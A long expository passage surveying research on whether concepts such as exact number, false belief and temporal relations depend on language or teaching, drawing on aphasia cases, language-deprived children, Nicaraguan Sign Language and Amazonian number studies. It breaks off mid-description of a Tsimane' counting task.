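# Human concepts that depend on language and cultural teaching

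## What does it mean for a concept to depend on language or teaching?

A concept is a mental representation used to sort, remember and reason about things of one kind, such as dogs, triangles or debts. Infants form some concepts before they know any words. Others seem to require a language, a community that uses it, or deliberate teaching. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have long disagreed about which concepts these are. The main candidates are exact number, false belief, object and color categories, spatial relations, emotions, the speech sounds that letters stand for, and institutions such as money. The question also matters for brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence whose learning algorithms would resemble those of the human brain. If such a system learned outside human culture, it might lack the concepts that humans get from culture.

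Someone asked to lay out as many stones as there are nuts on a table can do it at a glance if there are four nuts. If there are nine, an adult who went to school will probably count. Someone with no number words can still succeed by setting one stone against each nut, provided the nuts stay in view. If the nuts are covered first, the person has to remember exactly nine. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words, match even large sets one to one but fail once they must remember the quantity, according to a review by Xie and Alanwar (2026), *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* This result alone doesn't show whether number words create the concept of nine or only help people remember a quantity they can already think about. The Pirahã might also have little practice with tasks of this kind.

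### Five claims that often run together

The most modest claim is that language only names a concept a person already has. For example, a child who can already tell dogs from cats learns which of them English speakers call "dog". The claim gains support when creatures without the word group the right things together, including new examples. Xie and Alanwar note that pigeons learn to pick out photographs that contain a person, and can then do the same with photographs they have never seen. The claim fails if people without the word cannot draw the distinction even on a nonverbal test that they understand.

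A word may also draw attention to something the learner could already perceive. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) describes studies in which calling a bigger object "daddy" and a smaller one "baby" helped children solve problems about relations between objects. The psychologist Gary Lupyan has proposed a mechanism, the label-feedback hypothesis, described in the review *Neurolinguistic Relativity*. He suggests that a name becomes associated with the features that distinguish its category, and that activating the name then feeds back into perception and makes those features more prominent. If a word only directs attention, a nonverbal pointer such as a colored outline or a reward should work about as well, so when such pointers consistently fail, the learner must have lacked something other than attention.

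Another claim is that language helps people learn a concept sooner. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) cites experiments in which people learned named categories more easily than unnamed ones, with their nonlinguistic experience held constant. On this claim, people without the word still learn the concept, but later. Evidence that they learn it just as early, or never learn it, would count against the claim.

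A stronger claim is that people need a symbol every time they have the thought, as most people need paper for long multiplication. If so, blocking language during a task should block the thought. Experimenters do this with shadowing, in which participants repeat speech aloud as they hear it. Xie and Alanwar report an experiment in which disoriented adults could not combine the shape of a room with the color of a wall while shadowing, but could while clapping a rhythm. This comparison is informative only to the extent that the two distractions are well matched. In *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development*, Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2009) criticize a similar experiment on reasoning about beliefs because the rhythm task had pauses that gave participants time to think and the speech task had none. If the thought survives while language is blocked, it does not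 need language every time, but it may still rely on another kind of symbol. Fedorenko and colleagues point out, for example, that the numeral "9" is a symbol but is not specific to language.

Finally, language may help make the thing we are thinking about what it is. A banknote can buy bread only because people accept it as money, and it is hard to see how they could agree on that without communicating. The test here concerns the world more than anyone's mental abilities. Unlike a dog, which is a dog whatever people accept, a banknote would be only a piece of paper if people stopped accepting it as money.

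Each of these claims can be made about teaching instead of language, because a teacher may name a concept, point it out, help people learn it faster, supply a notation for it, or pass on the rules of an institution.

### Core knowledge and linguistic relativity

Identifying what language adds to human concepts requires knowing what infants can represent before they learn words. Their early representations of objects, number, space and agents are usually called core knowledge. For number, core knowledge includes two systems. Parallel individuation keeps track of up to three or four objects at once, which is why four nuts are easy to keep track of. The approximate number system, which humans share with other animals, estimates larger quantities with an error that grows in proportion to the quantity. Neither system represents exactly nine, so anyone who has that concept must have acquired it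 some other way.

A concept might depend on having any language at all, or on having a particular one. Linguistic relativity, the hypothesis linked with Benjamin Lee Whorf, is that speakers of particular languages think or perceive differently because of those languages. In its strong form, a language fixes which thoughts its speakers can have. This is easy to refute, because it takes only one clear case of people drawing a distinction their language lacks. In its weak form, a language affects what speakers notice or remember, or how quickly they sort things. This is much harder to refute, because a small effect can appear in one task and not in the next. According to *Rethinking the Origins of Cross‐Language Effects* (Hagihara, Barbir and colleagues, 2026), the current consensus is that such effects are graded and depend on context.

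Their own experiment shows how a plausible version of the weak form can fail. English speakers use "put in" for both a ball in a box and a key in a lock, where Japanese has separate verbs for fitting in, sliding into a slot and passing through a hole. For fastening clothes the pattern reverses. English has "zip", "button" and "buckle", while Japanese speakers typically use one general verb. The researchers showed 236 children aged two to four an action, described it with a broader or a narrower verb, and had each child choose objects to do the same thing with. If a verb's range guides interpretation, broad verbs should have led to broad choices, but children in both languages mostly chose narrowly whether the verb was broad or narrow. Oddly, the exception was specific verbs that speakers of the language seldom use for such actions, which did not produce narrow choices. In this experiment,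 then, a verb's range did not determine how broadly children thought about the action.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the idea of learning a basic concept is confused. On his account, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis and checking it against experience. A child learning "green" would have to try out something like "the things they call green are the green ones". But a child who can frame that hypothesis can already think of things as green, so she is only learning the English word for a concept she has. People can build complex concepts from simpler ones ("bachelor" from "unmarried" and "man"), but the simplest ones can't be learned, so he concluded that they must be innate, even if experience has to trigger them. Fodor held that people think in a mental code, the language of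 thought, which has its own symbols and rules for combining them and is distinct from any spoken language.

If this is right, language can name concepts, direct attention to them and perhaps speed up their use, but it cannot give a mind anything the mind could not already express.

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, replied in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) that not all learning consists of testing hypotheses in a vocabulary the learner already has. A child can first memorize a set of symbols, called placeholders, that have fixed relations to one another and almost no other meaning. The child then uses analogy and other kinds of inference to fill them in with content from core knowledge, and the finished system can express things that no earlier system could. Carey's main example is the counting list. Fodor's defenders answer that the child can't draw the right analogy without already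 being able to represent what the placeholders will come to mean.

The disagreement between Fodor and Carey depends largely on what "already able" means. A programming language can express a sorting routine that nobody has written yet. In the same sense, a newborn may be able to express "exactly nine" but still need years, and a culture that supplies a counting list, to put the concept together. On this reading, Fodor's logic holds, and Carey is right about most of what the experiments test.

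### Needing language to acquire a concept and needing it to use one

Apperly and colleagues compare the development of a concept to the construction of a building. A shortage of either scaffolding or cement slows the work, and one has to look at the finished building to discover that only the cement must stay. Similarly, children might need language only to acquire a concept, or they might also need it to keep using the concept afterward. Studies of children alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, but studies of adults who have lost their language can.

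Aphasia is the loss of language after brain damage, most often a stroke in the left hemisphere. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men with severe aphasia, S.A., S.O. and P.R. All three could calculate, even though they did no better than chance at telling "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man".

| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
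| Spoken reversible sentences (chance: 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (chance: 16.5) | 60/66 | 61/66 | 60/66 |
| Addition | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |
| Subtraction | 19/20 | 19/20 | 19/20 |
| Multiplication | 19/20 | 13/20 | 17/20 |
| Division | 19/20 | 11/20 | 16/20 |
| Expressions with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

The bracket problems are structured like embedded clauses, yet the men seldom made the mistake of just working from left to right. So an adult's ability to do arithmetic doesn't depend on grammar or, apparently, on number words. S.A. converted spoken numbers between 20 and 100 into digits correctly less than half the time, and S.O. could rarely write the word for a quantity. But all three men made no errors with Arabic numerals up to 20. Because they had lost much of one learned code, number words, but kept another, Arabic numerals, their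 results leave open whether exact calculation needs some learned code.

Similar cases exist for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behavior. The standard measure is the false-belief task, which involves predicting what a person with a mistaken belief will do. S.A. did better than chance on versions with little language in them, and another patient, M.R., got five out of five on a version told entirely in pictures. The most detailed case is P.H., whom Apperly, Samson and colleagues described in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar* (2006). P.H. could not understand sentences with an embedded clause about what someone wrongly believes, which some researchers think children need in order to reason about false beliefs. P.H. made one error on nonverbal tasks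 and none on a harder task that required seeing that one woman wrongly believed a second woman to be mistaken. However, P.H. still grasped the difference between words like "know" and "think", so the case is evidence about grammar but provides little evidence about vocabulary.

The same seems to be true of logic. People with severely impaired language can do well on logical reasoning tasks, according to *Separating logic and language*, MIT's report on Kean, Fung and colleagues' (2026) *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*. Fedorenko and colleagues also find, in brain scans of healthy adults, that the brain's language areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, logic and reasoning about other minds. Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, counts the aphasia cases as evidence for Fodor. The cases do suggest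 that thought has a medium other than English, but they don't show where the concepts in that medium came from.

Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, object that the patients in the famous cases lost mainly grammar. They kept many word meanings, as the picture-matching scores in the table show, and perhaps some inner speech. Patients who can neither produce meaningful language nor match simple words to pictures do worse on reasoning tasks. The objection is fair, but brain damage that severe may also destroy neighboring tissue with other functions. For that reason, Apperly and colleagues give more weight to one patient who keeps an ability without language than to several who lose both.

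The largest of these studies, *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* (Duricy, Durisko and Fiez, 2025), tested 104 stroke survivors. Those with more severe aphasia were worse with exact numbers, but not at judging which of two clouds had more dots. Part of this link arises because two of the four tests behind the exact-number score required participants to listen to spoken numbers. Duricy and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Fedorenko's group because their tests required less computation and more translation between words and digits.

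All of these adults learned language before losing it, so their cases are evidence about whether concepts still need language once they have been acquired. Varley and colleagues allow that number words may still matter when children acquire numerical concepts. Lupyan and colleagues go further and take the intact theory of mind in aphasia as a sign that language plays its role early in development. Fedorenko and colleagues counter that the brain areas for language are already separate from those for reasoning in young children. But the children in those scans were about four, and Fedorenko and colleagues concede that almost nothing is known about the language areas between six months and three years, when children learn most of their first words.

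### How researchers study acquisition, and what can go wrong

The most direct evidence comes from language deprivation, which means growing up with little or no access to any spoken or signed language. This happens mainly to deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign. Lupyan and colleagues stress that such children struggle with theory of mind and spatial reasoning, while Fedorenko and colleagues stress that they can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. These claims are compatible. But a child without language also misses conversation, much of school, and most of what other children learn by being told, so a missing concept might be due to any of these losses.

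Comparisons between cultures are hard to interpret because peoples whose languages differ in number words usually also differ in years of school, wealth and how often strangers ask them to solve puzzles. The languages themselves also differ in many connected ways, and Hagihara and colleagues say that no experiment on natural languages can isolate one of them. They partly address this by testing two domains, clothes and containers. If Japanese children were simply more attentive to detail, they should show it in both domains, whereas an effect of vocabulary should reverse between the two.

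Comparing people within one population who differ in vocabulary, schooling or the age at which they met their first language removes some of this problem, but the evidence is still correlational. For example, children with better grammar score higher on false-belief tasks, and so do children with better executive function (working memory, planning and the ability to suppress a first response). Apperly and colleagues conclude from the adult evidence that executive function remains necessary throughout life, while grammar matters only during development, if at all. The two correlations therefore have different explanations, although they look alike in children.

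Training studies give better evidence, because the experimenter decides at random who learns the word. Teaching children or other primates a word or symbol for "same" can enable them to solve problems about relations that they previously could not. The control group has to get the same examples and adult attention without the word, or the gain may come from practice. Even a successful lesson doesn't show that the word is necessary, since learners might also acquire the concept another way.

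Animal studies are most informative when the animals succeed, because a concept that a pigeon has does not require human language. We learn little from a failure, since pigeons differ from people in many ways besides language. Rhesus monkeys can learn to link Arabic numerals with quantities, which shows that the link does not depend on speech, but people trained them, so their success does not show that the link can be learned without teaching.

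With any of these designs, researchers can mistake confusion about the task for a missing concept, and this risk is greatest when they test people with little language or schooling. Apperly and colleagues describe a study of adults with damage to the right hemisphere in which 8 of 11 gave the wrong answer when asked where a person with a false belief would look for an object. The experimenters then asked a second group where the person would look *first*, and five of six answered correctly. The groups were small and not closely matched, but the added word may explain the difference, in which case the first group's wrong answers don't show that they lacked the concept of false belief.

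## What do people who grow up without a language lack?

Language deprivation is most extreme in children who grew up with hardly any human company. The two best-known cases are Victor of Aveyron, who lived wild in the woods of southern France until people caught him in 1800, and Genie, whose father kept her locked in a bedroom in Los Angeles until 1970. Teachers then spent years trying to give each of them a language and recorded the results.

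### Victor and Genie

A young physician, Jean Marc Gaspard Itard, taught Victor for five years and guessed that he was about 13 when they started. Victor never learned to speak properly. One of his few words was *lait* ("milk"), which he used for almost anything, mostly to show pleasure. He could still make himself understood. An observer quoted in Itard's 1801 memoir described how Victor asked him for water by leading him by the hand to a jug and striking it. Another witness watched Victor shell beans for his dinner. He put the pot on his right and the beans on his left, threw out the moldy ones, added water, set the pot by the fire and burned the empty pods as fuel.

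Itard also ran what we would now call experiments. He drew a key, a pair of scissors and a hammer on a blackboard, pointed to one drawing and waited for Victor to fetch the object. Victor refused, or brought all three. But he liked things to be in their places, so Itard hung each object under its drawing for a while, then took the objects down and handed them to him. Victor put each one back correctly. When Itard rearranged the drawings, though, Victor hung the objects in the old order, so he had only remembered the positions. Itard kept adding and shuffling drawings until there were too many positions to memorize, and Victor then began to look from object to drawing and match them. Itard next replaced the drawings with written names, but however often he repeated the lesson, Victor did not connect a name with its object.

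Victor was very slow to understand symbols, but he was capable of it: with different methods, he later learned to fetch objects by their written names. His earlier trouble moving from a drawing of a key, which looks like a key, to the word, which doesn't, therefore doesn't show that he lacked the idea of a symbol. Itard had borrowed that earlier method from the Paris school for deaf pupils, where children who had never heard speech got past this step, although they had other signers around them.

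Genie was isolated from the age of 20 months until the authorities found her at 13 years and 7 months. Her father strapped her to a child's toilet by day and bound her arms and legs in a crib on most nights. *Linguistically deprived children* (Vyshedskiy, Mahapatra and Dunn, 2017) reviews her case and others like it. People in these cases can learn hundreds of words but have lasting trouble with grammar and with prepositions like "behind" and "under". Five years into her rehabilitation, Genie scored 29 out of 36 on a nonverbal test of completing patterns, so she could reason about shapes. Vyshedskiy and colleagues nevertheless argue that none of her nonverbal tests showed that she could combine several objects in her imagination.

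Even the basic record of Genie's language is in dispute. A critical review, *Contradictions and Unanswered Questions in the Genie Case* (1995), finds serious discrepancies between the published accounts of what she could say and understand. *Revisiting the Case for 'Feral' Humans* concludes more broadly that existing descriptions of such children mostly rule out useful inferences about what was wrong with their language, or why.

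The main problem, which better records would not solve, is that these children lacked much besides language. Genie was malnourished, had hardly been able to move, and had gone without affection for most of her life. Either child might also have had a disability from the start. According to the biographical article *Jean Marc Gaspard Itard (1775–1838)*, Philippe Pinel, a famous psychiatrist and Itard's teacher, thought Victor was an "idiot" who could not benefit from education. Victor's progress proved Pinel wrong about education, but not necessarily about the disability. Itard's methods can't have helped either, since he once held Victor out of a fourth-floor window to stop his tantrums.

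Less extreme neglect raises the same difficulty. *Language Outcomes in Adults with a History of Institutionalization* suggests that people who spent their early childhood in institutions may have language problems because neglect weakened their general ability to learn, including their ability to notice which sounds tend to go together. If so, their poor language could result from the damage rather than cause it.

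### Deaf people who had company but no language

Some deaf people grow up in affectionate families but without a language. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports that between 90% and 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language. Deaf people who grow up without a language show the effects of lacking one more clearly than Genie does, because they have food, freedom and company. Vyshedskiy and colleagues found only eight carefully documented cases of deaf people who had no language until after puberty and were tested after years of teaching.

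These people did well with single words and much worse with relations between things. E.M. could usually handle a noun paired with an adjective, and his mistakes were almost always in shape, not size or color. He did better than chance with spatial prepositions but still found them difficult. I.C. could not use signs for left and right, or for on top and underneath, to describe where objects were. But a woman in the review could arrange pictures into a logical sequence, though less well than Genie, so she had some grasp of how one event leads to another.

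Vyshedskiy and colleagues propose that relations are so hard because combining several objects in imagination requires strong connections between the front and back of the brain, and that these connections develop only if a child uses a language with syntax early in life. To test this, three neuroscientists ranked the tasks by how many objects a person must imagine together and how much of the back of the brain the task needs. The higher a task ranked, the worse people did.

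But many of the high-ranking tasks test whether someone understands a sentence, such as an instruction to touch your nose after you touch your head. Someone who has never mastered "after" will fail this however good their imagination is. The researchers acknowledge that trouble with words or grammar could also explain the failures, and they inferred the weak connections from test scores rather than brain scans. The cases do support a narrower claim, that people who start late rarely master grammar. That fits evidence from much milder delays. *Effects of Age-of-Acquisition on Proficiency in Polish Sign Language* finds, like earlier studies, that the later people first learn a sign language, the less sensitive they are to its grammatical rules.

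*A Man Without Words* (1991), by the sign language interpreter Susan Schaller, vividly describes an adult meeting language for the first time. In a class in Los Angeles, Schaller met a deaf 27-year-old Mexican man, whom she calls Ildefonso. At first he copied whatever she signed. She then stopped addressing him and acted out lessons with an imaginary pupil, playing both parts while he watched. After many attempts, he suddenly understood that the sign for a cat meant a cat, and he began asking for the names of everything in the room.

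Ildefonso seems to have lacked the idea that things have names, but he must already have had a concept of cats, or Schaller's miming could not have worked. For cats, at least, he only had to learn the name. But this is a single story, which his teacher wrote up years later. Nobody tested his reasoning before he began to sign, and we could learn little from his later memories about how he used to think.

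### Homesign

Most deaf people without a language develop their own gesture system, called homesign, to communicate. A homesigner typically begins in childhood by pointing at things and miming actions for hearing relatives. Over time, the gestures settle into a vocabulary and the child starts to combine them in regular ways.

Linguists who have studied homesign closely have found more structure in it than Vyshedskiy and colleagues, who describe it as good for simple commands and short on syntax. Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, cite work showing that deaf children order their gestures in consistent ways that do not appear in their mothers' gestures, so the children can't simply have copied them. Gagne and Coppola add that adults' homesign can have a grammatical subject, like "dog" in "the dog chased the cat", and regular patterns in how signs are built. Homesign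 still falls well short of a full language.

Gagne and Coppola report that even after 20 or 30 years, relatives don't fully share a homesigner's gesture system. The reason seems to be that hearing people gesture only to the homesigner and never to each other. They use speech for everything else, so they have little reason to learn the finer points, and they never see two fluent users in conversation. The homesigner also never learns from anyone else who depends on the system, and has nobody to pass on any regularities to.

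### The school in Managua

Until the 1970s most deaf people in Nicaragua were in this situation and had little contact with each other. In 1977 a school opened in Managua with 25 deaf pupils, and by 1979 it had 100. A vocational school for adolescents opened in 1980, and by 1983 the two schools had more than 400 deaf pupils. All the children had hearing parents, and none knew a deaf adult who signed. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success, but they let the children gesture on the buses and in the school grounds. There the pupils began to converge on a shared system, which became Nicaraguan Sign Language. When the language was about 40 years old, the Language Acquisition and Development Research Laboratory at Barnard College estimated that 1,500 people used it as their primary language.

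Researchers divide signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language into cohorts by when they entered the community. The first cohort entered by about 1983, the second later in the 1980s, and the third in the 1990s. People mostly keep signing the way they did when they were young, so comparing the cohorts shows roughly how the language changed over those decades. Kocab, Senghas and Snedeker (2016), in *The emergence of temporal language in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, summarize what each cohort contributed. The first had a stable vocabulary, number signs, a distinction between nouns and verbs, and ways to show who did what. The second added systematic ways to describe left and right, to use space to show who receives an action, and to talk about mental states. The third has so far mostly refined what it inherited, including the ways of talking about time described below.

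To find out whether adults or children made these changes, Senghas and Coppola studied how signers use space. In many sign languages, a signer can make "see" and then "pay" toward the same side to show that the same man was seen and paid. Twenty-four signers, 13 from the first cohort and 11 from the second, watched a two-minute cartoon and retold it to a deaf friend.

| Average per signer | First cohort | Second cohort |
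|---|---|---|
| Years of signing | 14 | 8 |
| Uses of space to show that signs concern the same thing, per verb | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Other uses of space, per verb | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Meaningful units signed per minute | 194 | 234 |

The second cohort was more fluent than the first and used space more often for this one purpose, despite having far fewer years of practice. This is the opposite of what we would expect if experience had driven the changes. The cohorts differed in their use of space only among people who had joined the community by the age of ten. Follow-up work found a similar split in comprehension. Second-cohort signers took a shared location to mean that the signs concerned the same person. For first-cohort signers, a sentence with the signs for "see" and "pay" in the same location could also mean that one man was seen and another paid.

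Each comparison within an age group involved only eight people, and the differences were barely statistically significant. But the pattern makes sense if children reorganize a language as they learn it and adults mostly can't. Senghas and Coppola suggest that one childhood is too short to build a whole language, but each new group of children can start from what the previous group left.

### Events and time

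*Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) examined how signers describe movement, comparing ten signers from each cohort with ten hearing Nicaraguans who gestured while speaking Spanish. When something rolls down a hill, the rolling (its manner) and the descent (its path) happen together, and a gesture can easily show both at once. English uses separate words, "roll" and "down". The hearing people's gestures showed manner and path together, and the first cohort's signs mostly did too. The second and third cohorts more often made one sign for the manner and then another for the path. Separate signs look less like the event, but signers can reuse them, for example by combining "roll" with "up".

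First-cohort signers may still have been able to think about rolling separately from going down. Kocab and colleagues looked more directly at the difference between saying something and thinking it, in a study about time. They paired up 26 people who had all begun signing by the age of six. Both members of a pair watched two videos, then one described a chosen video and the other had to pick it out. In some trials, both videos showed a person doing the same four unrelated things, such as hanging a picture, drinking, buttoning a coat and skipping, but in a different order. In other trials, two events overlapped in different ways. For example, a man might start and stop walking while a woman kept spinning on a seat, or they might start and stop together.

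All three cohorts could communicate the order of events. Members of the first cohort mostly signed the actions in the order they happened, and their partners chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When events overlapped, the first cohort did no better than chance, while the other two did well. Second-cohort signers often combined signs like "wait" and "stop" with a technique in which each hand represents one event and the timing of the hands shows when the events happen. The third cohort relied more on this technique alone.

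To test whether the first cohort failed to notice the overlap or just lacked a way to describe it, the researchers went back to the two weakest communicators from each of the first two cohorts and asked them only whether two videos were the same or different. On the overlapping events, the first-cohort pair got 81% right and the second-cohort pair 88%, which is no real difference. In a pilot study, first-cohort signers also seemed to understand second-cohort descriptions better than those of their own cohort.

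This is evidence against the strong form of linguistic relativity, at least for time, because these people could see a distinction they had no reliable way to express. But the evidence comes from only four people, who could replay the videos, and it doesn't show whether they could remember such distinctions for long or reason with them.

Number signs showed a similar lag. Signers in every cohort could say how many objects were in a row of up to five. When asked which object in the row was blue, second-cohort signers gave the right position 85% of the time and first-cohort signers 57%. First-cohort signers sometimes expressed "third", but their language had no standard way to do it.

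### What people can do without a language

People who grow up without a language can still take part in much of ordinary life. Gagne and Coppola worked with four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35, none of whom had more than a year and a half of school. They report that homesigners engage readily with friends and strangers and show none of the social difficulties found in autism. Other researchers have found that Nicaraguan homesigners hold jobs and handle money, even though they have trouble representing exact numbers above about three.

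The homesigners also understood that other people see things differently. In one task, the researchers held up two photographs back to back, such as a cat on one side and a cap on the other, and asked what the experimenter could see. All four homesigners answered perfectly. They did as well as first-cohort signers and unschooled Spanish speakers on a harder version, which asked how an object looks from the other side, and on a task that required remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. They fell behind on false-belief tasks, which required keeping track of what someone believed.

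People who grow up without a language most clearly lack grammar and the many things that others learn by being told. They do have concepts of objects, causes, the order of events and other people's points of view. They probably lack fewer concepts than the cases of Victor and Genie suggest, but with such small samples it is hard to be sure which ones.

The Nicaraguan case also shows how quickly a group can develop some of what its members lack. The linguist Guy Deutscher has argued that words like "before" and "while" are fairly recent cultural inventions, because the oldest Babylonian and Hittite texts nearly always relate events in the order they happened. Within about two decades, Nicaraguan signers developed ways to express complicated timing. Kocab and colleagues point out that signers may have an advantage because they can use two hands at once, while speakers have only one mouth. Even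 so, the case suggests that such tools don't have to take thousands of years to develop.

This required a community. Homesigners live in the same country, among the same buses, shops and written Spanish, but none of them has built a full language alone. New children seem to have been essential too. Kocab and colleagues suggest several reasons why one generation was not enough: people have to agree on a form, some linguistic devices can't develop until simpler ones are stable, and adults may no longer be able to absorb the changes. The new devices may also have helped signers think as well as converse, since the second cohort outperformed the first on false-belief tasks and at finding hidden objects after being disoriented.

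But the children in Managua did not have to invent everything themselves, because they lived in a city full of people who counted, used calendars and paid for things. Even without understanding Spanish, they could have picked up the idea of counting by watching hearing people count on their fingers. Their history is good evidence that a group of children can create a grammar in a few decades, but it doesn't show how long the same children would have taken to invent numbers if nobody around them had any.

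## Can people represent exact numbers without number words?

People without number words still have both core knowledge systems for number, parallel individuation and the approximate number system. What number words add depends on what these systems can already do.

Parallel individuation keeps a separate record in memory for each object. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (Quam, Carrigan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common test of this system in infants. A child watches up to three things go into a box, but the experimenter secretly keeps one back. After taking out the others, the child goes on searching for the missing one. She can do this without thinking "three", because she needs only a record that has no matching object. Infants of 12 to 14 months can keep track of three objects, and monkeys, fish and horses can also represent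 small quantities. But the system can hold only three or four records.

The approximate number system can handle much larger sets, but only inexactly. In the usual model, which Cheyette, in *Making Sense of Number, Bit-by-Bit*, describes, a person's estimate of n things is a random draw from a bell curve centered on n, with

standard deviation = w × n

where w, the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise that person's estimates are. Suppose that w is 0.15 and that someone has to lay out as many stones as there are nuts, without counting. They will get it exactly right if their estimate falls within half a stone of the true number. For four nuts, the standard deviation is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6. Half a stone is then 0.83 standard deviations, and about 60% of a bell curve lies within that distance of its center. For eight nuts, the standard deviation is 1.2, half a stone is only 0.42 standard deviations,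 and the chance of an exact match falls to about 32%.

By the same rule, people would misjudge a set of three about a quarter of the time. They almost never do, which is a major reason to believe in a separate system for small sets. But some psychologists think a single system with limited capacity could produce both patterns.

The rule also helps researchers tell whether someone is estimating. If they are, the spread of their answers should grow roughly in proportion to the size of the set.

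### Three studies of the Pirahã

The Pirahã have three words for quantity, *hói*, *hoí* and *baágiso*. In *Number as a cognitive technology* (2008), Frank, Everett and colleagues showed ten speakers spools of thread and asked how many there were. When the researchers began with one spool and added more, everyone called the single spool *hói*. When they began with ten and took spools away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word therefore seems to mean something like "few", and the language appears to have no word even for "one".

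Gordon (2004), in *Numerical Cognition Without Words*, tested seven Pirahã adults, although most of his data came from four men. He laid out a row of batteries and asked for a matching row. With the largest sets, which had up to ten batteries, people were right only about 75% of the time. When his row ran at a right angle to theirs, their accuracy with the larger sets fell to zero. Their average answers were still almost exactly right, so they must have understood the task. For sets larger than three, the spread of their answers was about 15% of the set size, similar to that of college students when they estimate. Gordon concluded that people without number words cannot represent even four or five exactly. He called this a rare case of strong linguistic determinism, in which a language prevents its speakers from having certain thoughts.

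Frank and colleagues repeated the work with 14 Pirahã adults, using spools and rubber balloons. The linguist Caleb Everett and Keren Madora did a third study with 14 other Pirahã adults, using the same materials (Everett 2013, *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*).

| Task | Correct in Frank and colleagues' study | Correct in Everett's study |
|---|---|---|
| Match a row of spools directly opposite | 54/56 | 32/56 |
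| Match a row with uneven gaps | 50/56 | not tested |
| Match a row at a right angle | 24/56 | 24/56 |
| Match a row after it is hidden | 24/56 | 24/56 |
| Match spools dropped one by one into a cup | 12/36 | not tested |

The two studies agree on the harder tasks. A success rate of 24 out of 56, or 43%, is about what the error rule gives for a set of six when w is 0.15. But they disagree about the easiest task, which matters most for Gordon's claim. Frank and colleagues take the Pirahã's near-perfect scores on it to mean that they know one balloon too many or too few would be wrong. On this view, number words are a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities across time and place, rather than the source of the idea of an exact quantity.

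Frank and colleagues suspect that Gordon's batteries rolled about on an uneven surface. Rolling can't explain Everett's result, since he used spools and balloons on a table. Everett also thinks misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because the errors grew with set size in the usual way. He suggests that differences between villages may be the explanation.

The easiest task may not test a concept of number. Someone can put a balloon opposite every spool without thinking about how many there are, just as a host can put a fork beside every plate. Success shows that people understand that each spool should have a partner, which is part of the idea of exact equality, but they could do this without representing the number nine. Failure is also hard to interpret, because if the task needs no number words, people who fail it may just not be used to requests for an exact match.

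Everett's attempts to test other senses show how easily participants could misunderstand the task. He stomped on the ground between one and five times and asked ten Pirahã speakers to copy him. They all copied one stomp correctly, but they responded to two stomps with an average of 3.75. An approximate number system with a Weber fraction of 0.15 would almost never mistake two for four, and parallel individuation should represent two exactly. Some participants probably understood that he wanted them to stomp, but not that he wanted them to match the number of stomps.

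### When a number word is missing, loose or blocked

The Mundurukú, another people of the Brazilian Amazon, have expressions for numbers up to five but use them loosely. In *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004), the linguist Pierre Pica and colleagues reported that the Mundurukú could compare and add quantities far larger than any they could name. They did almost as well as French speakers with sets of up to 80, according to Discover's *Counting Without Numbers*. But they failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?* gives the example of five minus two, where the Mundurukú seemed to approximate and French speakers would calculate. The answer is only three, so the difficulty was probably in keeping track of exactly five items. The Mundurukú expression for five was little help, presumably because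 people did not use it to mean exactly five.

The French speakers had also been to school and lived in a society that cares about exact numbers. One way to separate these influences from language is to stop people who have number words from using them. In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) gave Americans the same kinds of matching tasks while preventing them from counting, and the Americans performed similarly to the Pirahã. Love, in *A Language Without Exact Numbers*, describes how people in Boston repeated a stream of speech aloud during the tasks and had to guess how many nuts were in a can. In *Verbal interference suppresses exact numerical representation*, Frank, Fedorenko and colleagues (2012) matched the difficulty of different distractions for each person and found that only the verbal one had this effect, which suggests that the effect wasn't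 due to speech being more demanding.

These Americans obviously had the concept of nine, and they still fell back on estimating when they couldn't use the word. So the Pirahã's failures on the memory tasks don't prove that they lack the concept. They may only lack a way to hold on to nine while they do something else. (Adults with aphasia who can still calculate are not an exception, because they have kept Arabic numerals.)

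### The Tsimane'

A better comparison is between people who share a culture but differ in how many number words they know, as do the Tsimane', who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon. Their language has words for numbers up to 100 and borrows larger ones from Spanish, but some adults know only a few number words. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022) tested 30 Tsimane' people in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*. According to MIT News' *Study suggests words are needed to think about numbers*, half could count to a limit between 6 and 20, and the other half could count to at least 40.

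In *We're only able to mentally represent an exact number ...*, Young (2022) describes a task in which an experimenter laid out a line of white pebbles stretching away from the participant, who had to lay the same number of glass pebbles in a line from side to side. High counters started with 10 pebbles, and low counters started with two fewer than the highest number they could count to. The next line had two more pebbles after each correct match and one fewer after each mistake. Testing stopped after three failures at the same number, three correct matches of 20 or more pebbles, or 20 trials.

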